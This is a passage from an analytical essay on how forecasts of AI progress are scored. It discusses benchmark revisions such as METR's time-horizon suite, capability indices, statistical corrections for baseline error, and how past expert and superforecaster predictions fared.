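| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
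| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Horizon estimates generally fell for old systems and rose for new ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over the short window between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, however, estimated growth fell from 1.07 doublings in version 1.0 to 0.58 in version 1.1. Taking the baseline from version 1.0 and the outcome from version 1.1 gives 1.21 doublings, more than either version gives on its own.

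*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) fitted a line through the log horizons of the seven systems measured on both versions. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1. If experts correctly forecast two doublings on version 1.0, version 1.1 would show 2.4, and a tester who ignored the change would report a pace ratio of 1.2.

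Seven systems are too few to correct this precisely. Costa calculates that a slope can be reliably distinguished from 1 with so few systems only if it differs by at least 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared systems. The slope also depends on the scale. For six systems tested on both MMLU, a set of exam questions, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in percentage points.

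Scores can also change even when the tasks stay the same. When METR moved to different testing software, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the old tasks, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Some of this was random variation between runs, but GPT-4o did significantly worse with the new software.

Indices that combine several benchmarks have the same problem. In September 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, and the revisions closed a five-point gap between two models within about a week. A forecast about the gap could have been right or wrong depending on the day it was checked.

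### Combining many benchmarks

A capability index reduces noise by estimating one ability from many scores. Ho and colleagues fitted the model

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{score}) = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$$

where $C_m$ is the ability of AI model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply scores on it rise with ability. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the values that gave the smallest squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. Since only differences between ability and difficulty matter, they set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 to fix the scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies this method to a growing collection of results.

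The index avoids the ceilings of individual benchmarks because it can draw on new, harder ones once AI has nearly solved the older ones. It also seems less noisy. On held-out models, it predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved steadily by 0.55 units a year on the index (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extrapolating this trend worked fairly well in the September 2024 test described earlier, though the result was slightly too low. Extending the trend to October 2028 and converting it into task lengths gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a wide interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks even though the trend on the index is stable.

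An index has its own errors. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks tend to be too high because few models do well on them yet, and later results can change the estimated ability of old models. A tester therefore needs to save the version of the index that existed when the experts made their forecasts. The index also describes each model with a single number, but Anthropic's models do better than it predicts on programming and worse on a test with images.

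The index gives each model a single ability score, so it can help estimate the overall pace of improvement but can't test forecasts of which benchmarks will improve first. It can still be used to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its results on the others, which gives a second estimate of each baseline.

### A second measurement

A second baseline can remove the bias completely. Suppose another run gives $y_0' = y_0^* + u'$, with an error unrelated to the first run's. Use it to calculate a second version of the forecast gain, $Z = F - y_0' = G^* - u'$. Economists would call $Z$ an instrument, because it varies with the true forecast gain but not with the error in the original one. The slope is then

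$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_1, Z)}{\operatorname{Cov}(G, Z)} = \frac{b_1\operatorname{Var}(G^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(G^*)} = b_1$$

In the earlier example, this gives 0.25 instead of 0.40. Averaging the two baselines would only lower the estimate to 0.33. The instrument makes the standard error 25% larger for the same spread of residuals, which seems acceptable when the bias is this big.

A simpler option for someone interested only in the timing is to use one baseline for the forecast gain and the other for the realised gain. The slopes are then too small, at 0.20 and 0.60, but the first window's share is the correct 25%.

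All of this depends on the errors being unrelated. Two runs by the same tester may share a fault in the software or the marking, and the bias returns if the tester fixes that fault before the next measurement. Independent measurements are scarce. Of the 71 results on AI progress in Costa's collection, 52 come from METR's time-horizon programme, so comparing them is a weaker check than comparing results from different testers.

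Repeated runs of the same system would also show how large the noise is. With an estimate of $k$, the tester can reverse the formula and calculate $b_1 = \hat b_1(1+k) - k$. If $\hat b_1$ is 0.40 and $k$ is 0.25, $b_1$ is again 0.25. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of $k$, because if the real $k$ were 0.1, $b_1$ would be 0.34.

### Keeping an old version

The simplest protection against version changes is to freeze the tasks, the scoring and the testing software when the experts make their forecasts. The tester can still publish a better version but has to keep running the old one until the target date. This keeps the baseline and the outcome on the same scale.

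Frozen tests also keep their faults. METR removed 15 tasks from version 1.0, and its revisions mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that AI could pass by exploiting a loophole. If no system used a loophole at the baseline but every system uses it later, the higher scores would look like progress. Questions may also leak into training data, and a test that AI has nearly solved can't measure further progress. Freezing a test therefore works much better for a forecast of the next year or two than for one of 2040.

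For longer periods, testers need to run a common set of systems on the old and new versions whenever they change the test. Costa recommends choosing these systems from the whole range of old scores. METR could retest only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others, so it would help to keep a few old models available for retesting.

### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

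A perfectly measured benchmark could still be a poor guide to useful work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time horizon is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer can mark all the tasks in the original suite, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require using a limited resource sparingly. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people.

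Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports a similar objection with data from inside AI companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes long at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times faster. That could explain much of the gap but would still leave a factor of three or four.

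A constant gap wouldn't invalidate tests of progress, because it cancels out when counting doublings, as a constant error in human times does. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied.

OpenAI's figures partly support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Treating these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing a logistic curve through both points for each month gives a rough idea of the horizons:

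| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doublings in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1.4 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

At 50% success, the time horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the trend on METR's tasks. At 80%, it barely changed because the curve became flatter. The 80% figures are much less certain, since they are extrapolated well beyond the two points. Researchers may also have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hide some progress.

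METR accepts part of the objection. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR warned that the index behind its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. METR included tasks that require judgement in its November update to try to fill this gap.

The objection affects how an official can use the test's result, but not whether a forecast of a FrontierMath score is short-range, since that forecast is about FrontierMath. Experts might know which benchmarks will improve first without knowing which kinds of work will. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work could serve as a separate test. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. If OpenAI kept publishing such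 rates for enough types of work, a panel could forecast each one, and a tester could run the same window regression on them.

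## What scored forecasts of AI progress show

Several sets of AI forecasts, made one year to several decades ahead, have now been scored. Scorers mostly asked whether forecasters expected too little progress or too much, a question about average pace. There is much less evidence on whether forecasters ranked the capabilities correctly, which is what determines whether their forecasts are short-range.

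### One year

The AI 2025 survey can be used to test both, because its benchmark questions share a target date. Epoch AI reports these figures for the end of 2025. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain | Realised gain |
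|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 33 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 | 47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38 | 38.7 |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16 | 16.7 |
| RE-Bench (own scale) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The forecasters got the average pace nearly right. The total gain on the four benchmarks scored in percentages was 1.20 times the forecast if FrontierMath's starting score is taken as 2%, and 1.23 times if it is taken as 24%.

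The window here is the whole forecast period, so a perfect forecast would have a slope of 1. With FrontierMath at 2%, the average forecast gain is 33.375, the squared deviations from it sum to 66.7, and the slope is

$$\frac{(-0.375)(25.9) + (-6.375)(47) + (2.125)(48.1) + (4.625)(38.7)}{66.7} = \frac{-28.1}{66.7} = -0.42$$

With FrontierMath at 24%, the average forecast gain is 27.875, the squared deviations sum to 226.2, and the slope is

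$$\frac{(5.125)(25.9) + (-0.875)(47) + (7.625)(48.1) + (-11.875)(16.7)}{226.2} = \frac{260.1}{226.2} = 1.15$$

The forecasters therefore seem to have ranked the benchmarks either slightly backwards or almost perfectly, depending on the baseline. The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact with either baseline, but the higher one makes its forecast gain the smallest instead of the largest, which raises the slope towards 1.

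Both slopes are too uncertain to support a conclusion. Their 95% confidence intervals run from −6.9 to 6.1 and from −3.1 to 5.4. In the second regression, 5 of the 24 possible orderings of the realised gains give a slope at least as high as the observed one.

Other baselines are also defensible. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, and o3 scored at most 18.7% on them. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, an interim check from May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland add that the survey gave respondents an outdated figure for Cybench, since the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The three also rejected o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because the model had five attempts at each problem, although Epoch AI lists it as the baseline after o3.

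| Baselines that differ from the table above | Slope |
|---|---|
| None (FrontierMath at 2%) | −0.42 |
| FrontierMath at 18.7% | 1.02 |
| FrontierMath at 24% | 1.15 |
| FrontierMath at 24%, Cybench at 45% | 0.68 |
| FrontierMath at 24%, SWE-bench Verified at 71.7% | 1.99 |

Converting the gains to logits changes the result again, to 0.69 with FrontierMath at 2% and 0.46 with it at 24%.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and o3 appeared partway through. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was close to the result, although neither group's was. The early group expected a gain of roughly 9 points from a baseline of 2%, but the real gain was 38.7 points. The later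 group expected roughly 27 points from a baseline of 24%, but the real gain was 16.7. A fairer regression would treat the two groups separately and give each the baseline it saw, which requires each group's medians for all four benchmarks.

The interim check covers the first four months. By then, the SWE-bench Verified record had risen 15 points to 70%, while the median forecast was a gain of 33 points by the end of the year. OSWorld had risen about 18 points, roughly half the median forecast of 35.5. The benchmark with the larger forecast gain did improve more, but the two forecasts were only 2.5 points apart, so this is a weak test of whether forecasters ranked the benchmarks correctly. FrontierMath could not be used because it had passed the early respondents' median before 2025 began, and Cybench could not be used because nobody had published a score for o3. The two remaining benchmarks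 are too few for a meaningful regression on the early window.

Forecasts of the best published score also depend on what companies choose to publish. Some respondents gave low figures for Cybench because they thought companies would hide strong hacking results, and the median forecast was furthest off on that benchmark. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so the 72.6% figure and the baseline come from different versions.

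Outside the benchmarks, the forecasters more clearly misjudged which measure would grow faster. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow 3.4-fold, from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to grow 4.4-fold, from about 0.45% to 2%. Revenue grew 6.5-fold, to $30.4 billion, while the share of Americans grew only 1.4-fold, to 0.625%. An outdated baseline explains part of the revenue error, but revenue still grew 4.8-fold from the corrected $6.4 billion.

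The respondents aren't typical experts. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior, and half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Their accuracy on the average pace of progress may not carry over to a panel like LEAP's.

### One to five years

LEAP's benchmark forecasts fared much worse. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. The record reached 94% in September 2026. Scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro passed the forecasts even sooner. The survey closed on 20 December 2025 with an expert median of 14% for 2026, but according to Todd, the best score was already 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a lower figure, 33% for GPT-5.2, but even that matched the median forecast for 2030.

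These percentages are based on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's summary. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% therefore amounts to about two solved problems, and a score of 5 out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 points. The experts' forecasts were too low, but this one result can't show by how much.

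FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro also allow a crude check of whether experts can rank benchmarks by how fast scores will rise. Experts forecast that by 2030 scores would rise 56 points on FrontierMath, from 19%, and 26 points on LiveCodeBench Pro, from about 7%. FrontierMath scores rose about 21 points in the last five months of 2025, while LiveCodeBench Pro scores rose at least 26 points within weeks of its survey. LiveCodeBench Pro therefore improved faster at first, despite its smaller forecast gain. But the two periods start at different times and differ in length, and two benchmarks are too few for a regression.

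A third LEAP question can't be used to test ranking because experts forecast only the best closed model's mean score on four benchmarks: two parts of FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2 (a set of abstract puzzles). From a starting score of 30%, the median forecasts were 35% for 2025, 50% for 2027 and 70% for 2030. The average hides the differences between benchmarks that a window regression needs. Four separate questions would have preserved those differences but taken panellists longer to answer.

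The question about a Millennium Prize Problem had three dates, so we can check whether the experts expected a higher rate early on than the constant 5.9% a year implied by their 60% forecast for 2040. They didn't. Murphy and colleagues give medians of 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030, which imply the following yearly rates:

| Period | Chance of success in the period, if none before | Yearly rate |
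|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 to 2027 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 11% | 3.9% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 50% | 6.7% |

The panel put most of its probability after 2030, and AI solved one of the problems in September 2026. Several panellists gave low figures for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and the award, so they may have been forecasting the award rather than the solution. Others gave high figures because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. OpenAI published first, but advance information like that statement could make forecasts short-range.

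Revising a baseline can change how much growth a forecast implies. Todd reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, and that the result was 5.7%. The experts had seen a baseline of 2%, so they were forecasting a doubling. The study behind that baseline was later revised, and its new range has a midpoint of 4.1%. Against that midpoint, the same forecast implies no growth.

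#### Todd's scoring of October 2026

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. In this account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule for them is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months, a time ratio of 0.33 to 1. Progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace forecast in the AI 2027 scenario, which is also within that range.

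Todd scored many forecasts of records before their target dates, when a forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. In Todd's own LEAP forecasts, for example, the two definite misses were both too low. The one forecast that may prove too high, $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, was still open. By contrast, the AI 2025 organisers scored every benchmark at its target date and found one miss in each direction, on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

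But timing can't explain the size of the largest errors. The FrontierMath score was already 19 points above the experts' median forecast for 2030, with more than four years to go. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, yet forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

Todd traces many of these errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and anyone who did the same would have been too low on nearly every benchmark. Because the same mistake lowers every forecast, ten such misses are little more evidence about the forecaster than one, and they are no evidence about ranking.

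Some of Todd's observations do concern ranking. Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics, while most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Mathematics wouldn't stand out if everyone had merely underestimated AI by a constant factor, so the panels seem to have misjudged where progress would be fastest as well as how fast it would be. However, any set of forecasts has a largest error, and Todd picked out mathematics after the results were known.

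### Three years

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to the four AI outcomes. MATH is a set of competition problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
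|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are strong evidence that both groups expected too little progress. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the evidence is much weaker than those odds suggest, because the outcomes aren't independent and one unexpectedly fast trend could have produced all four.

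The same probabilities provide almost no evidence about ranking. Both groups found the Olympiad result the most surprising and the QuALITY score the least, but this shows only where they were most wrong. Testing ranking would require the forecast gains on the three benchmarks, and three data points would be even weaker evidence than the four from 2025.

The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The forecasters therefore misjudged which technologies would advance quickly. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both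 fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. That may be why the two groups' overall scores were almost the same.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend. By the standard of the encompassing tests described earlier, there is therefore no evidence that the forecasts held information beyond the trend about three years ahead. This conclusion covers all 38 questions together. Many of them concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, where "no change" works very well, though it would have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

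#### Does near-term accuracy say anything about the long term?

The tournament's organisers also compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's forecasts of catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Similarly, in the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

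On one reading, the two kinds of forecast draw on different knowledge. Someone may follow product releases closely enough to predict next year's benchmark scores but have no special insight into whether AI will cause a disaster in 2080. If so, near-term accuracy can't settle disputes about the long term, and LEAP's plan to identify accurate forecasters and then consult their long-range views will achieve little.

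The other reading is that the comparison was too weak to find a real relation. Luck plays a large part in a score based on 38 questions, and it weakens any correlation. If a fraction $q$ of the variation in measured accuracy reflects real skill, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q}$$

If the true correlation were 0.3 and skill accounted for a sixth of the variation, the observed correlation would be about 0.12 on average. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of that size would usually miss such a relation. The best and worst groups of participants were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, although a comparison sample from the public did far worse.

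The second reading seems safer to me, partly because the organisers could only correlate accuracy with how much risk people expected. Nobody will know for decades whether those expectations were right. Suppose the true risk is moderate, and skilled forecasters cluster around it while unskilled ones scatter evenly above and below. Skill would then predict long-range accuracy very well but have zero correlation with the level of risk they expected. Comparing how widely views vary among accurate and inaccurate forecasters might detect this.

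More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when three-year and eight-year accuracy can be compared. This will be a much better test of whether skill carries over from shorter to longer forecasts, because outcomes will be known for both.

#### An earlier contest

Forecasts from 2021 also underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Progress was much faster than they expected, and their forecasts were too low again in a follow-up for 2023. Experts' forecasts were even lower, whereas in the 2022 tournament experts gave higher forecasts than the professional forecasters. Because the contest covered only two benchmarks, it adds to the evidence on average pace but not on ranking.

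### Decades

AI Impacts has asked researchers about dates much further away. In its December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd, but AI did it in less than two years.

The median forecast of 2054 missed by almost three decades, far more than that of LEAP's panel, which put the even-odds date before 2040. But the two forecasts were almost identical for the near term. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of 2054 implies 2.3% a year and a 4% chance by September 2026. LEAP's experts, who answered about nine months later, implied a chance of about 4.5% by the same month. The event was about equally surprising under both forecasts, so it can't show which group had the better long-range view.

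These surveys have other weaknesses as evidence about distant dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked for a date gave a 50% chance of such machines within 40 years, while those asked for a probability gave 30% for the same period. Since wording alone makes that much difference, the forecasts must contain a good deal of noise.

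#### A rare test of ranking

The 2016 survey produced something close to a proper ranking test. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the surveyed researchers' median dates for 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and winning at poker. It judged that AI had achieved ten of them, and the researchers had expected about nine. This is one of the best results in the record for predicting the average pace of progress.

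Its measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Researchers had named the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Rethink Priorities rounded down to the nearest of these levels, or up to 10% for anything lower, which left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. AI had achieved six of the 24 and the task at 90%, so the score is

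$$\frac{6(0.9)^2 + 18(0.1)^2 + 7(0.5)^2 + (0.1)^2}{32} = \frac{6.80}{32} = 0.21$$

The score would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times as close. Rethink Priorities also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got 0.31. It cautiously concluded that the researchers had some idea which areas would progress fastest.

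That single shuffle scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is 0.27. About 11% of shuffles score at least as well as the researchers did. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which matches the nine expected successes, would have scored 0.216, against 0.213 for the researchers. Varying the forecasts by task therefore improved the score by only about 0.003. The median 50% date was ten years away both for the tasks AI had achieved and for those it hadn't.

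Rounding makes the researchers look less accurate here because it treats a task forecast for six years away like one forecast for fifty. A test that uses only the order of the 50% dates avoids this problem. Across all pairs of one achieved and one unachieved task, the achieved task had the earlier date 61% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten achieved tasks, chance would produce a result that good about 15% of the time. The researchers may have known something about the order, but the evidence is weak. The number of achieved tasks is also uncertain, with Rethink Priorities' own 90% interval being 7 to 15.

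Rethink Priorities also found that the errors varied by field, with AI progressing faster than forecast in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. Mathematics later progressed faster than forecast too. The two longest forecasts on the list were both in mathematics, at 35 years for winning the Putnam competition for university students and 50 years for generating and proving top theorems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. In robotics, AI was forecast to fold laundry in five and a half years but still could not do so in 2023.

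Researchers in the next survey, in 2022, may have done worse. According to a reader's comment on the analysis, they still placed several tasks about five years away, though ChatGPT achieved some of them within months and AI had already achieved at least one. If that is right, these researchers were wrong about what AI could already do, so their long-range answers are unlikely to have contained much information about the following months.

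### Distance, difficulty and who is forecasting

These forecasts answered different questions, so comparing them is not a sound way to tell whether accuracy falls with distance, even though they appear good at one year, poor at three and hopeless at thirty. Suppose forecasters miss by 5 points on predictable benchmarks and by 25 on unpredictable ones, however far ahead they forecast. A one-year survey with four predictable benchmarks and one unpredictable one would have an average error of 9 points. A five-year survey with one predictable benchmark and four unpredictable ones would have an average error of 21 points, more than double, even though distance had no effect on accuracy.

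Long-range surveys tend to ask about harder things, because asking in 2016 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem within a year would have seemed pointless. Progress was also unusually fast in the years covered by forecasts from 2022 and 2025, whereas researchers' sense of the average pace was about right for the years covered by forecasts from 2016.

Comparing forecasts on the same benchmark removes differences in difficulty, but the forecasts can still differ because different people made them. Around the start of 2025, respondents to the AI 2025 survey gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of that year. In August, Todd, who was bullish by LEAP's standards, gave 32% for the end of 2026. Todd's forecast should have been higher, because it was for a later date and the record score can't fall. Part of the gap probably comes from the baseline, since the AI 2025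 organisers showed forecasters a score of 24% and LEAP's showed 19%, and the rest comes from differences between the forecasters.

A clean comparison requires the same people to forecast the same benchmarks for several dates. LEAP's questions have that design, but fast progress is making them less useful. The FrontierMath record is already 94%, so it can rise by at most six percentage points by the end of 2030.
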